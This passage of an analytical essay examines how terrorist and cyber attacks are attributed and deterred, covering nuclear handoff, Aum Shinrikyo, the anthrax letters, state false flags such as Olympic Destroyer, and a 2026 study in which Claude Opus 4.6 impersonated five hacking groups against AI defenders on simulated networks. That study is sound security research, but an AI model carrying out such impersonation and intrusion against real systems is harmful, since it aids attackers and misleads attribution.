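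So for these few targets, a restricted defender needs defences against a rival state nearly as good as those it needs against an anonymous group. It also has an option that doesn't work against the group. A government could warn its rivals that it will treat any intrusion into nuclear command networks as preparation for a first strike rather than as spying. The warning would raise *w* for the targets whose loss would harm the defender most. It would also make a misattributed intrusion much more dangerous, since the defender would have publicly said it was ready to retaliate.

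## How often the perpetrators of terrorist attacks are identified

Records of thousands of terrorist attacks help show how often investigators find the attacker. Lieber and Press (2013), two American political scientists, used these records in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*. Officials in Washington had worried that a hostile government might secretly give terrorists a nuclear bomb, let them destroy an American city and escape retaliation because nobody knew where the bomb had come from. This fear was a large part of the case for invading Iraq in 2003. Lieber and Press concluded that investigators would almost certainly trace such an attack, first to the group and then to the government behind it.

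They argue that a leader would attack through terrorists only if he feared retaliation and expected nobody to find out he was responsible. If he didn't fear retaliation, he could use his own forces, which he controls better.

### A decade of attacks

No terrorist has ever detonated a nuclear weapon, so Lieber and Press studied ordinary attacks. They used the Global Terrorism Database, which lists the responsible group where its researchers could identify one. *Who's afraid of nuclear terrorism?* (The Wilson Quarterly, 2013) reports that their data covered more than 18,000 attacks worldwide between 1998 and 2008. Some entries can be coded in more than one way, but Leah (2013), in *Article Review 25*, reports that the overall identification rate stayed between 40 and 45 percent under the different codings.

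Investigators identify the perpetrators of deadlier attacks more often. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013) cites identification rates of 40 percent for attacks that killed four or fewer people and 73 percent for attacks that killed more than 100. Identification rates were highest in rich countries with capable intelligence services. Lieber and Press, in *The Sham of All Fears*, count 37 attacks that killed ten or more people on the territory of the United States or a major ally. Investigators identified the attackers in 36 of them, or 97 percent.

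Lieber and Press explain the pattern by how hard governments investigate. Their Belfer Center policy brief, *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, lists the ordinary methods that solve these cases, such as phone intercepts, informants, routine detective work and tips from allies. Governments put more resources into this work when an attack kills more people. Even hostile governments may help to clear their own names, as Iran and Pakistan did after September 2001.

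Greater investigative effort is probably only part of the reason the deadliest attacks are solved more often. They may also be easier to solve because more people take part in them. Killing 100 people with guns and bombs usually takes an organisation, and organisations have members who talk, phones to intercept and earlier attacks to compare. A small group that used AI to kill thousands would face an enormous investigation, and would probably be caught if effort matters most. If the group's size matters more, it might be as hard to find as one that had killed two or three people. The figures can't show which matters more, because lone attackers and tiny groups have seldom killed on that scale.

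The 97 percent figure is also based on only 37 attacks. If one treats them as a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 86 percent to nearly 100 percent. The percentages don't show how long each identification took, which matters a great deal to a government deciding whether to strike back.

### Attackers who keep quiet

However, many terrorists want people to know what they did. If most identifications come from the groups' own announcements, the figures overstate how easily investigators could find an attacker who kept quiet.

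However, Abrahms and Conrad (2016), in *The Strategic Logic of Credit Claiming*, calculate that groups claimed only about one in seven of the attacks in the same database between 1970 and 2011. If that proportion also held from 1998 to 2008, and if every claim led to an identification, then claims accounted for 14 percentage points of the 40 to 45 percent of attacks whose perpetrators were identified. The rest would be attacks that nobody claimed but that the database's researchers attributed to a group. On those assumptions, the researchers identified the attacker in 30 to 36 percent of unclaimed attacks, so staying silent lowers a group's chance of being identified but is far from guaranteeing anonymity.

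Claims of responsibility may help less in identifying who committed a massacre. Abrahms and Conrad find that groups are less likely to claim attacks on civilians, which bring them political trouble and more pressure from security forces. Since the deadliest attacks mostly hit civilians, the 73 percent figure presumably includes many attackers who claimed nothing. Abrahms and Conrad give three examples of unclaimed attacks that known organisations are believed to have committed: the 1994 bombing of a Jewish centre in Buenos Aires, which killed 85 people, the 2008 assault on Mumbai, which killed 160, and the 2014 stabbings at Kunming railway station, which killed 29. Press adds that the United States had firmly attributed the attacks of September 2001 to al-Qaeda well before the group took credit.

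The evidence doesn't show how many of these attributions were correct. The database relies on public reports, so an attack that everyone wrongly blamed on a familiar group would count as a successful attribution. This error is most likely when someone has planned a false flag, which is the case a defender should worry about most.

### From the group to its sponsor

Identifying the group would do little to deter members who were ready to die, as al-Qaeda's hijackers were. Lieber and Press are concerned with the government that supplied the group, so they also have to link the group to its sponsor. For this they rely on reasoning about which governments and groups would trust each other, because no comparable set of cases exists.

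A government that gave a terrorist group a nuclear weapon would be trusting the group with its own survival. The group would have to be competent, hit the agreed target and keep the secret forever. A sensible leader would therefore choose a group he had worked with for years, and investigators would know about that relationship. Lieber and Press think it implausible that Pakistan would entrust its future to Hezbollah, which Iran sponsors, or that Iran would rely on Lashkar-e-Taiba, which is based in Pakistan. They found that few established groups have state sponsors, and that most of those have only one or two sponsors. Of the six governments that sponsored terrorists, only Pakistan had nuclear weapons or enough material to make one. Where the evidence was doubtful, Lieber and Press sometimes chose the classification that weakened their own argument. For instance, they listed Iran as a sponsor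 of al-Qaeda, which Press calls a close call.

Ordinary terrorism suggests that the second step can be slower and more contentious than they allow. Argentine prosecutors did not formally accuse Iran of ordering the Buenos Aires bombing until 2006, 12 years after the attack, and Iran denied it. After the Mumbai assault, Indian police captured a gunman and soon established that Lashkar-e-Taiba was responsible. The extent of Pakistani officials' involvement remained in dispute, and India did not retaliate with force against its nuclear-armed neighbour.

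Lieber and Press, quoted in the Wilson Quarterly, doubt that a government would show such hesitation after a nuclear attack. If Hezbollah destroyed an Israeli city and Israel suspected Iran of supplying the bomb, they ask, could anyone imagine Israel's leaders holding back out of "deep humanity and lingering doubts about sponsorship"? This is a fair point, since the Mumbai attacks killed 160 people and a government that had lost a city would be under far more pressure to act.

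The argument can also hold at rates much lower than 97 percent. Suppose a sponsor expects a 73 percent chance that investigators identify the group, a 50 percent chance that they then trace it to the sponsor, and a 50 percent chance that the victim then retaliates. The overall risk of retaliation is about 18 percent. If retaliation would do the regime ten times as much harm as the gain it hoped for, any risk above 10 percent should deter it. But if the worst it expected was a round of sanctions that did twice as much harm as the gain, the risk would have to be above 50 percent. So the case for deterrence is strong for a nuclear handoff and much weaker for lesser attacks, where investigators try less hard and the punishment is milder.

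A sample of attacks with ten or more deaths leaves out costly attacks that kill nobody. The National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism Threats* (2024) mentions one such attack, the sabotage of Doel 4, a Belgian nuclear power reactor, in August 2014. The reactor shut down automatically, and the saboteurs remain unidentified even though Belgium is an American ally with a capable police force.

### Tracing the material

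The most serious gap in the second step is that the list of nuclear-armed sponsors omits North Korea. Levi (2008), in *Deterring State Sponsorship of Nuclear Terrorism*, considered it the only nuclear state whose leaders might deliberately give a weapon to terrorists if they didn't fear retaliation. Litwak (2016), in *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism*, agrees and quotes former US defence secretary Robert Gates as saying that North Korea would "sell anything they have to anybody who has the cash to buy it." A seller doesn't need a long and trusting relationship with the buyer, so investigators who identified the group might find no past ties to a sponsor and would have to start with evidence from the bomb itself.

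Nuclear forensics is the science of tracing nuclear material to its source by extracting identifying information from it. Investigators compare what they find with the known characteristics, or signatures, of material from particular countries and facilities. Levi describes incomplete records of these signatures as a basic limit on what the United States can do. He thought American capabilities were substantial in 2008 but that no strategy should depend on near-perfect attribution. Governments could fill many of the gaps in these records by sharing data about their own stocks, but they are unlikely to do so if the data might help justify bombing their countries.

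Press thinks that optimists, who believe forensics will identify the source, and pessimists, who point to the missing records, both put too much weight on laboratories. In past cases, investigators relied mostly on intelligence and diplomacy. Lieber and Press therefore want officials to stop complaining about the gaps in public, since a hostile leader who hears such complaints may overestimate his chances of staying anonymous. Levi also wants potential suppliers to believe that the United States can find them, and suggests proving it by tracing the small amounts of smuggled material that police intercept fairly regularly. But he warns against boasting, because if Americans believed that their government could always identify the source, they would demand immediate retaliation after an attack, perhaps before investigators had reached an answer.

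North Korea is one of the easier countries to trace nuclear material to. International inspectors spent years at its main nuclear site, and Levi believes that the United States probably has samples of its material. The main complication is that other countries have built reactors of the same design, which investigators would have to rule out.

Even a perfect match would show only where the material came from, not whether North Korea's leaders or a corrupt official had sold it. Levi thinks it extremely unlikely that the United States could ever be certain which. If the United States promised to retaliate only after proving intent, the leaders could authorise a sale and then deny it. Levi therefore favours threatening retaliation on strong but imperfect evidence, whether or not the leaders had approved the transfer.

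Levi and Litwak differ on how severe the response should be. Litwak suggests an explicit warning that a deliberate transfer could lead the United States to overthrow the regime without using nuclear weapons. Levi favors a heavy conventional attack on military targets that leaves the regime in place, because North Korea might already have supplied a second bomb, and its leaders would have no motive to help find it if they were about to be overthrown. Levi's argument seems right once a bomb has gone off, but before then the harsher threat probably deters more, provided the North Koreans don't expect the Americans to reason as Levi does.

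### Stolen bombs and negligent states

A group might also steal its material. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation agrees that no sane government would hand over a nuclear weapon, but thinks this is so obvious that the statistics add little, and that theft is the more realistic danger. The world held about 1.39 million kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 2013, and security was poor at some sites, notably in Russia and Pakistan. Leah adds that the source might be an individual such as A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist who ran a black market in nuclear technology.

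Lieber and Press assess deliberate transfers, so the possibility of theft doesn't refute their argument. They also address the worry that a guilty government could pretend its bomb was stolen. Press predicts that Iran's supreme leader would hang an adviser who proposed destroying two Israeli cities, blaming a rogue commander and trusting Iran's enemies to be merciful.

Denying official involvement has worked, though, for offences less serious than the destruction of a city. Litwak recounts how A. Q. Khan's network supplied North Korea, Iran and Libya with equipment or designs for enriching uranium. Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, assured President Bush that Pakistani officials had not been involved. Many experts doubted this, but the Bush administration wanted Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda and evidently decided not to impose sanctions. It would have weighed the decision differently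 if a city had been destroyed. The United States did nothing to punish Pakistan's government, even though it had identified the source of the technology beyond reasonable doubt.

When terrorists really have stolen the material, the victim has to decide whether to punish the country they stole it from. In February 2008 Stephen Hadley, Bush's national security adviser, said the United States would hold "fully accountable" any state that supported or enabled terrorists seeking weapons of mass destruction. The Obama administration repeated the policy in 2010. Levi pointed out that "enabling" could include carelessness, and argued that threatening careless states would make an attack more likely.

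He gives three reasons. Russia and Pakistan already have terrorists of their own to fear, and a bomb in Moscow or Islamabad would hurt them more than any plausible American retaliation. The threat of retaliation also gives them a motive to keep out American experts, who might collect signatures from their facilities. Above all, it discourages a government from reporting a theft while there is still time to recover the bomb.

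Some invented numbers illustrate this last effect. Suppose a government discovers that a weapon is missing. If it says nothing, there is a 50 percent chance of an attack and, if one occurs, a 30 percent chance that investigators trace the weapon back, so its risk of punishment is 15 percent. If it raises the alarm, an international search cuts the chance of an attack to 20 percent, but everyone would know whose weapon was used, so its risk of punishment is also 20 percent. The government is therefore less likely to be punished if it keeps quiet, even though this makes an attack two and a half times as likely. A promise not to punish governments that report thefts would remove this incentive.

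If investigators instead have an 80 percent chance of tracing the weapon, a government that stays silent runs a 40 percent risk of punishment and does better to report the loss. Levi uses this reasoning to justify treating North Korea more harshly than Russia or Pakistan, whose material he thought American investigators would find much harder to trace.

Litwak is more sympathetic to the existing policy. The phrase "fully accountable" doesn't commit the United States to any particular response, and he thinks the uncertainty could lead Pakistan to guard its weapons better. He quotes the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge, who doubts that Pakistan would ignore another Khan if it expected to suffer for an attack with traceable material. *Uncertain Justice for Nuclear Terror* also recommends an ambiguous policy, because nobody knows how well attribution would work. But ambiguity is least useful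 in the hours after a theft, when an official deciding whether to call Washington needs to know what will happen if he does, as he would under Levi's promise.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Making chemical and biological weapons doesn't require material from a few guarded stockpiles, so investigators can't start from a short list of governments. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made its own nerve agent. On 27 June 1994, nine months before its attack on the Tokyo subway, it released some in Matsumoto, where judges were due to rule on a land dispute involving the cult. The attack eventually killed eight people.

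Police first suspected Yoshiyuki Kono, a local man who had reported the emergency and kept chemicals at home. Kono was innocent, and his wife was among the victims. In November 1994, almost five months after the attack, police found chemical traces of the nerve agent near an Aum compound. A national newspaper reported the discovery on 1 January 1995. The police still did not move against the cult immediately, because its status as a registered religious organisation made them cautious and they had little experience of chemical weapons.

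Police eventually planned large raids for late March. Aum learned of the plan and attacked the Tokyo subway on 20 March, apparently to disrupt the raids, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. The raids began two days later. Police arrested the cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, in May, and Japan executed him and 12 followers in 2018.

A database would count both attacks as attributed, since the police did identify Aum, but they acted too late to prevent the second. By March the cult expected a police raid whatever it did, so it had little reason to hold back, and it could still attack. Earlier raids would have prevented the Tokyo attack even if nobody had been sure who was responsible for Matsumoto. Identifying a group like this early is valuable mainly because it lets the defender stop the next attack.

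### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and two senators. According to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), the letters killed five people and made 17 others ill. They carried the date of the September attacks and slogans such as "Death to America", which suggested that Islamist terrorists had sent them.

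The investigation of the anthrax letters was about as thorough as Lieber and Press could expect any investigation to be. Investigators worked more than 600,000 hours, interviewed over 10,000 witnesses on six continents and examined more than 1,000 possible suspects. Yet for years they could not tell whether a foreign state, a terrorist organisation or an individual had sent the letters. In August 2002 their interest in Steven Hatfill, an innocent man who had worked at the US Army's infectious disease laboratory, became widely known.

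Investigators made their breakthrough with genetic tests that scientists had to develop for the case. In 2007 they concluded that the anthrax derived from a single batch at the same army laboratory. Hatfill had never had access to it. Bruce Ivins, a researcher there, had been in charge of the batch, and the investigators came to believe he had acted alone. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, and the Department of Justice closed the case in February 2010.

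No court ever tested the evidence against Ivins. The Register's *The anthrax scare* (2010) describes how his defenders and various conspiracy theorists reappeared as soon as the government announced its conclusion. More sober doubts came in 2011, when a committee of the National Academy of Sciences found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax in the letters had come from. The government replied that its case had never relied on the science alone.

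The letters killed too few people to be among the 37 attacks with the 97 percent identification rate, although they fell within the same decade and country. The case suggests that investigators' effort can't fully make up for a lack of accomplices. If the official account is right, Ivins had no partner to inform on him, no sponsor and no organisation whose messages investigators could intercept. They took about six years to trace the material to a laboratory run by the government that had been attacked, and almost seven to settle on Ivins.

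## How past cyberattacks were traced and what followed

American investigators took almost seven years to settle on Bruce Ivins, but only about three weeks to find the teenagers behind Solar Sunrise, even though they first suspected the wrong country. This was in large part because the teenagers kept breaking into military networks, which gave investigators time to watch them. Someone who posts a few letters and then stops gives the police much less to follow.

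### Teenagers who looked like a state

The intrusions began on 1 February 1998, as the United States was preparing to send about 2,000 Marines to the Persian Gulf in a dispute over weapons inspections in Iraq. Iraq became a suspect partly because of this timing, according to government records published by the National Security Archive (2023), a research group in Washington. The intruders had also picked military targets, and some of their traffic passed through Emirnet, an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates that was one of the only gateways into Iraq. By 25 February they had broken into at least 11 Defense Department systems. None held classified information, but some were logistics systems the military needed to move its forces.

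These clues were all accurate, and nobody had planted them to frame Iraq, but they supported only a strong suspicion. The FBI told all its field offices in a memo that the scale and timing of the intrusions had "raised major concerns", but it did not name a culprit.

Investigators identified the intruders through ordinary police work. Harvard University, whose network the intruders had also entered, handed over its records, and the owner of another hijacked computer agreed to stop deleting old log files. Agents got a court order to intercept the intruders' data and used what they intercepted to obtain search warrants. According to an FBI memo, agents searched two homes in California on 25 February, and both suspects confessed in front of their parents. The two also gave information about an Israeli teenager, Ehud Tenenbaum, who had been guiding them.

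If an automated defender had struck back at the apparent source during those three weeks, it might have hit an Emirati internet provider or Harvard. A restricted AI defender could have repaired the weakness in the Solaris operating system that the intruders relied on without knowing who they were.

### States that posed as someone else

On 14 June 2016, the Democratic National Committee and CrowdStrike, the security company it had hired, blamed Russian intelligence for hacking the committee. The next day, Guccifer 2.0 appeared online and falsely claimed to be a lone Romanian responsible for the hack. The US government formally blamed Russia in October, and in July 2018 a grand jury indicted 12 officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency.

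The Justice Department's *Grand Jury Indicts 12 Russian Intelligence Officers for Hacking Offenses* describes some of the evidence. On 15 June, between 4:19 and 4:56 p.m., the officers used a server in Moscow to search for English words and phrases that then appeared in Guccifer 2.0's first blog post. Prosecutors said the officers had hoped to undermine the allegations against Russia.

The public saw this evidence only after two years. Until then, people without access to secret intelligence had to weigh the claims of a security company and the government against those of a supposed hacker. A cover story like this can be useful even if no investigator believes it, because it makes the public harder to persuade and so lowers *w*, the chance of retaliation.

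The deception at the 2018 Winter Olympics was more technical. During the opening ceremony in South Korea on 9 February, malware deleted data from thousands of computers. Parts of its code resembled the work of North Korean hackers, and according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ charges Russian GRU hackers for global malware campaigns*, some people believed North Korea was responsible. The choice of North Korea as a scapegoat fits Baliga and colleagues' model, which predicts that attackers will pose as someone aggressive and easy to imitate.

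Within about two weeks, unnamed American officials told reporters that Russia was responsible. In March, researchers at the security company Kaspersky showed that someone had forged one of the malware's headers, which records the tools used to build the program. The header matched North Korean malware but did not match the rest of the file. Russia also had a stronger motive. Its athletes could not compete under their own flag because of a doping scandal, while North Korea had sent its leader's sister to the ceremony.

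Formal charges did not come until October 2020. SecureWorld quotes John Demers, the assistant attorney general for national security, as saying that the attempt to blame North Korea had failed and that researchers had traced the malware to Sandworm. Sandworm is the security industry's name for GRU Unit 74455.

States still pose as activist groups. After the conflict between the United States and Iran began on 28 February 2026, a group called Handala Hack claimed several attacks and published personal information about people it had targeted. According to the Justice Department, Iran's intelligence ministry controlled the group's websites. The FBI linked four domains through shared leak sites, Iranian IP addresses and similar methods, and the department seized all four domains.

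Mistaking a small group for a state is more dangerous than the reverse, because it might lead a government to start a war. But mistaking a state for a small group lets the state go unpunished and attack again, and states have a reason to encourage that mistake.

### Sony Pictures and NotPetya

In November 2014, hackers who called themselves the Guardians of Peace wiped computers at Sony Pictures and published its executives' emails. They later demanded that the studio withdraw *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to kill North Korea's leader. The demand suggested that North Korea was involved, and on 19 December the FBI blamed the country for the attack. President Obama promised a proportional response. North Korea's internet connection failed for several hours in late December, but the US government never acknowledged causing the outage. On 2 January, Obama imposed sanctions on three North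 Korean organisations and ten people.

The US government then made such penalties standing policy. In April 2015, the Pentagon published a strategy that called for deterring cyberattacks by states and others, according to War on the Rocks' *In Search of Cyber Deterrence* (2015). At almost the same time, Obama authorised the Treasury to impose sanctions on anyone who launched such attacks on the United States.

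In June 2017, NotPetya spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world. It demanded a ransom, but it was sabotage made to look like crime, and victims who paid could not get their files back. The Justice Department's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* puts the losses of just three victims at nearly $1 billion. Britain and the United States blamed the Russian military in February 2018, and the White House promised international consequences. A month later, the Treasury announced sanctions on five organisations and 19 people, both for NotPetya and for interfering in the 2016 election. The Justice Department charged the six officers in October 2020 over both NotPetya and the attack on the Winter Olympics.

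The table gives the approximate time from the day each attack became public.

| Attack | Washington blames the state | Sanctions | Charges made public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sony Pictures, November 2014 | 25 days | 39 days | 3 years 9 months |
| Democratic National Committee, June 2016 | 4 months | 6½ months | 2 years 1 month |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | 7½ months | 8½ months | 3 years 4 months |

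The United States named the state in every case within eight months, but the responses were much weaker. Neither Russia nor North Korea extradites its citizens to the United States, so the charges carried little risk for people who stayed at home. Suppose an attacker puts *a* at 0.9 and regards sanctions as certain (*w* = 1). The sanctions will then deter it only if it would lose more than about 1.1 times what it gains. The Cipher Brief's *The Myth of Cyber Deterrence* points out that sanctions do less harm to a country as isolated from the international banking system as North Korea, and that this isolation may even make cyberattacks more attractive to it.

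NotPetya may also have spread further than its makers intended, since Ukraine was the main target. If so, even a much harsher threat might not have prevented the damage elsewhere, because attackers can't be deterred from causing damage they don't expect.

### A hacking company with state clients

On 26 August 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced that it had seized internet domains behind two hacking platforms, QScan and QTRouter. It attributed both to QTFY, a state-sponsored group employed by a Chinese company, Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology. In *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools used against Federal Reserve*, Greig (2026) reports that the main users were the People's Liberation Army and China's civilian intelligence agency, the Ministry of State Security.

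QScan searched the internet for vulnerable systems and could attack them automatically. QTRouter hid the hackers by passing their traffic through hijacked routers and similar devices. QTFY had exploited devices in more than 130 countries, so an attack could appear to come from a third country or from someone near the victim.

*China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory published the same day by the FBI, NSA and Cyber National Mission Force, describes a sample of the group's activity. The sample runs from a failed attempt on the Department of Energy in May 2018 to a failed attempt on an American election system in June 2026. In May 2024 the hackers took data from more than 300 organisations around the world. That September they used previously unknown flaws against three Energy Department laboratories and the National Institutes of Health.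 The Justice Department also lists the US Senate as a victim, but the advisory's sample includes only one incident there, a scan in March 2026 that did not lead to a break-in.

QTFY sold concealment but was careless about its own. It used its name in a Gmail address, and victims had begun sending complaints there by November 2019. In August 2020 a healthcare organisation complained that "attacking healthcare in a pandemic is just wrong." Investigators also found identifying strings in QTRouter's traffic, which indicated that Chinese government personnel in several regions were using the tool.

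A company like this is hard to classify as either a state or a small group. It did business with units of the Ministry of State Security, and its hackers included former soldiers who used their contacts to win contracts. But some of them also bought and sold hacking tools, and access to victims' networks, through freelance brokers. An intrusion that began with access from QTFY could therefore be the work of another buyer, and the advisory's timeline doesn't match particular intrusions to particular clients. The United States could more easily show that the company worked for the Chinese state than that an official had ordered a given attack.

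The company is identifiable, with a registered name, staff and contracts, but American police can't reach any of these without China's help. That leaves the domains as the only target. Uren (2026) explains in *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting* that both platforms had fixed domain names written into their code, so a court order could disable them. A more careful designer could have avoided this weakness.

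### The dispute over attribution and deterrence

The cases fit the view in Rid and Buchanan's *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2014) that attribution is a matter of degree and partly a political choice. The paper describes three levels of investigation. Technicians work out how an intruder got in, analysts study the operation and profile the attacker, and senior officials decide who was responsible and why. Uncertainty usually grows from one level to the next. In Solar Sunrise, investigators knew which flaw the intruders had used well before they knew who the intruders were.

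Attribution depends partly on politics, and Rid and Buchanan write that it "is what states make of it". Investigation is expensive, and governments try harder to find the culprit when the damage is greater, as they do with terrorism. They also decide how much certainty they need before they act.

Rid and Buchanan also reject the idea that the internet favours weak attackers over states. They argue that only states have the resources to attribute the most sophisticated operations with high confidence, and that one mistake by an intruder may expose the whole operation. The Moscow searches and the Gmail address were such mistakes. Attackers who leave more of the work to AI agents might make fewer of them. Rid and Buchanan accept that skilled investigators are scarce and that good attribution takes time, which a government may not have in a crisis.

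Nye (2015) argues that there is often enough attribution for deterrence to work. Egloff and Smeets observe in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* that, contrary to conventional wisdom, governments and companies have attributed much of the significant cyber activity.

Lindsay's *Tipping the Scales* (2015) uses a formal model to explain why there are many small anonymous attacks and few large ones. An ambitious attack takes more preparation and gives the attacker more chances to make mistakes. It also makes the victim more willing to pay for an investigation and to retaliate. On this view, the daily failure to deter petty intrusions is poor evidence of whether states can deter catastrophic ones, and deterrence works best against the attacks governments most need to prevent.

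NotPetya caused enormous damage and was successfully attributed, but the punishment did not grow in proportion, so the case supports only half of Lindsay's argument. QTFY fits better, because its clients could spy for eight years without doing anything dramatic enough to provoke a severe response. The rarity of catastrophic cyberattacks is also consistent with Lindsay's argument, but they could equally be rare because they are difficult or because states are saving them for a war.

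AI could weaken the argument by letting a small group do great damage without the large team and long preparation that help investigators. It could do the same for the deadliest terrorist attacks.

Fischerkeller and Harknett (2017), in *Deterrence is Not a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace*, reject the deterrence framework. They argue that deterrence succeeds when nothing happens, whereas activity in computer networks never stops. Everyone is connected to everyone else, attacks take few resources, and each new version of a program changes the systems both sides are fighting over. Fischerkeller (2017), in *Toward a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace*, adds that sophisticated attackers can conceal themselves, so a defender may not know whom to threaten.

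Harknett's objection goes beyond anonymity. In a 2017 interview with Fifth Domain, *Meet the scholar challenging the cyber deterrence paradigm*, he said that nobody can contest the destructive power of nuclear weapons, but the other side can resist conventional ones. He considered cyber threats even more contestable and concluded that cyber operations "actually preclude deterrence". He and Fischerkeller want the United States to act continuously, anticipating which weaknesses an opponent might exploit and exploiting the opponent's own. US Cyber Command adopted much of this approach in 2018 under the name "persistent engagement".

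Their argument is convincing for espionage and everyday intrusions, which no major power has managed to deter. It is less convincing for an attack that kills people or cripples a country, because the victim's government can respond with a trade embargo or a missile strike, which are harder to defend against than malware. Lindsay is mainly interested in why severe cyberattacks are rare, and Harknett in why lesser ones are constant, so they disagree less than it first appears.

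Harknett says the work he recommends is mostly resilience and defence, with "countering and contesting" when necessary. An AI restricted from attacking other networks could do most of this work and leave the counterattacks to people.

### Whether indictments and sanctions reduced later attacks

The evidence is thin and consists mostly of individual cases. The British defence think tank RUSI (2025) left the evaluation of deterrence measures over a longer period, including their cumulative effects, for a second paper.

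It would be difficult to test fairly whether sanctions and indictments reduce attacks. Governments tend to sanction the most active attackers, so a simple comparison might show that sanctioned groups attack more than others, even if the sanctions reduced their attacks. Also, researchers can count only the intrusions that are detected. A group that changes its tools after an indictment may seem less active when it is only harder to recognise.

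The clearest measurements show how publicity affects attackers. In February 2013 the security company Mandiant published a report on a Chinese army unit that it called APT1. Rid and Buchanan write that the activity described in the report stopped for 41 days and stayed below normal until nearly 160 days after publication. If the unit worked at half its usual rate for the remaining 119 days, it lost about 100 days' work. That is a real loss, but a small one compared with the years the unit had already spent hacking foreign companies.

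The people behind the Careto operation dismantled it within an hour of Kaspersky's report, while those behind NetTraveler moved their servers to Hong Kong and carried on. Miniduke and Icefog also disappeared, even though Kaspersky had not named a suspect or a country. Their operators had little reason to fear retaliation because of those reports. They probably withdrew because defenders everywhere could now recognise their tools, which makes this an example of denial.

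Seizing domains and disabling botnets (networks of hijacked devices) also works mainly by denial, and the effects seem temporary. Uren counts QTFY's network as the third Chinese espionage botnet the United States had disrupted since December 2023. After the first of these operations, against the KV botnet, a sister network more than doubled in size. He describes a cycle in which the United States finds and disrupts a network, then China rebuilds it and resumes hacking.

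Russia's record suggests that the usual indictments and sanctions don't stop a determined state. In December 2016 the United States imposed sanctions on the GRU for interfering in the election. NotPetya followed six months later, and the attack on the Winter Olympics about eight months after that. The July 2018 indictment included members of Unit 74455, which was also responsible for NotPetya and the Olympics attack. According to the October 2020 indictment, the unit's hackers kept going until at least October 2019, and the Washington Examiner mentions an attack that year on Georgia's parliament. The penalties may have persuaded Russia to avoid another NotPetya, since the later attacks did far less damage, but the timing doesn't suggest that they reduced the number of attacks.

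North Korea also continued its attacks after the Sony sanctions. In 2018, American prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer over the Sony attack. They also accused him and others of stealing $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016 and of creating WannaCry, malware that disrupted British hospitals in 2017.

The best case for these measures comes from the American experience with China. In May 2014 the United States indicted five officers of the unit that Mandiant had exposed. The security company FireEye later reported that successful intrusions by Chinese groups had been falling since mid-2014. In September 2015, after American officials let it be known they were preparing sanctions on Chinese companies, Obama and President Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets for commercial advantage.

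China had much more to lose from American sanctions than North Korea did, so the threat may well have mattered. But Xi was also reorganising the army and cracking down on officers who hacked for private profit, and either could explain much of the decline. The agreement didn't cover ordinary espionage, and the Ministry of State Security and its contractors took over much of the hacking. In March 2025, the United States charged Chinese security officers and employees of i-Soon, another private hacking company (Paganini, 2025, *The U.S. DoJ charges 12 Chinese nationals for state-linked cyber operations*). i-Soon's clients in 2019 had included Unit 9086, a Ministry of State Security unit in Guangxi. By June 2026, the same unit had a business relationship with QTFY's parent company.

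## Experiments on attribution and on the willingness to retaliate

Investigators often connect an intrusion to a known group through the group's habits. The FBI, for example, linked the Handala Hack websites partly by their similar methods. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs a public catalogue called ATT&CK that lists the techniques analysts have seen each well-known hacking group use. A hacker who wants to be mistaken for someone else can read it too.

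### One model posing as five hacking groups

In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI model could use the catalogue in this way. An APT, or "advanced persistent threat", is the security industry's term for a skilled and patient hacking group that usually works for a state. They told Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to act as each of five groups: APT28 and Sandworm, both part of Russian military intelligence; APT29, part of Russia's foreign intelligence service; APT41, sponsored by the Chinese state; and North Korea's Lazarus Group.

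The model attacked two simulated networks of a kind that governments and armed forces use for training. The enterprise network imitated a technology company, with about 20 machines and few effective barriers between them. The segmented network imitated a healthcare provider and a government agency, with about 15 machines in separate compartments behind several firewalls. Another AI defended each network and had 30 minutes to prepare before the attack. The defender was also Opus 4.6 in half the runs and alias2-mini in the rest. Alias2-mini is a much smaller model made by Alias Robotics, the Spanish company where most of the researchers work. There were 20 runs of about six hours each, one for each combination of the five groups, two networks and two defenders.

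| Network | Defending model | Result | Machines lost per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enterprise | Opus 4.6 | Attacker won all 5 | 2 to 8 (average 4.6) |
| Enterprise | alias2-mini | Attacker won all 5 | 6 to 12 (average 9.8) |
| Segmented | Opus 4.6 | Defender held all 5 | 0 |
| Segmented | alias2-mini | Defender held 4, 1 draw | 0, except for 2 in one run |

The two machines in the last row fell after the defender's session had ended.

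Which side won depended on the network. The stronger defender lost about half as many machines on the enterprise network as the weaker one, but it still lost every run there. Detecting the attacker early didn't help much either. The fastest detection took eight minutes, and the attacker still captured every machine in that run. The most useful defensive step was replacing the preset passwords on the security tools before the attack started. In eight of the ten enterprise runs, the attacker took over the defender's own security-management software. Some defenders also hurt themselves. One locked itself out of its machines, and another ran a script that left behind a readable password, which the attacker found.

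This is fairly good news for restricted AI defenders. Even a tightly restricted system could change passwords and divide a network into compartments, or recommend these steps, and neither requires breaking into anyone else's computers.

However, the comparison covers only two networks, which differed in more than their compartments. In earlier work on the same networks, an AI attacker with no opponent needed about 4 hours to capture the enterprise network completely and about 48 hours to capture the segmented one. The attackers in the new study had about 5.5 hours, so the segmented network might have survived largely intact even without a defender. Balassone and colleagues reply that more time would have changed nothing, because the attackers had no new approaches left to try and were repeating the same scans well before the end. A more capable attacker might find new approaches, and Anthropic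 has released stronger models since Opus 4.6, which dates from February 2026.

### What the imitation was worth

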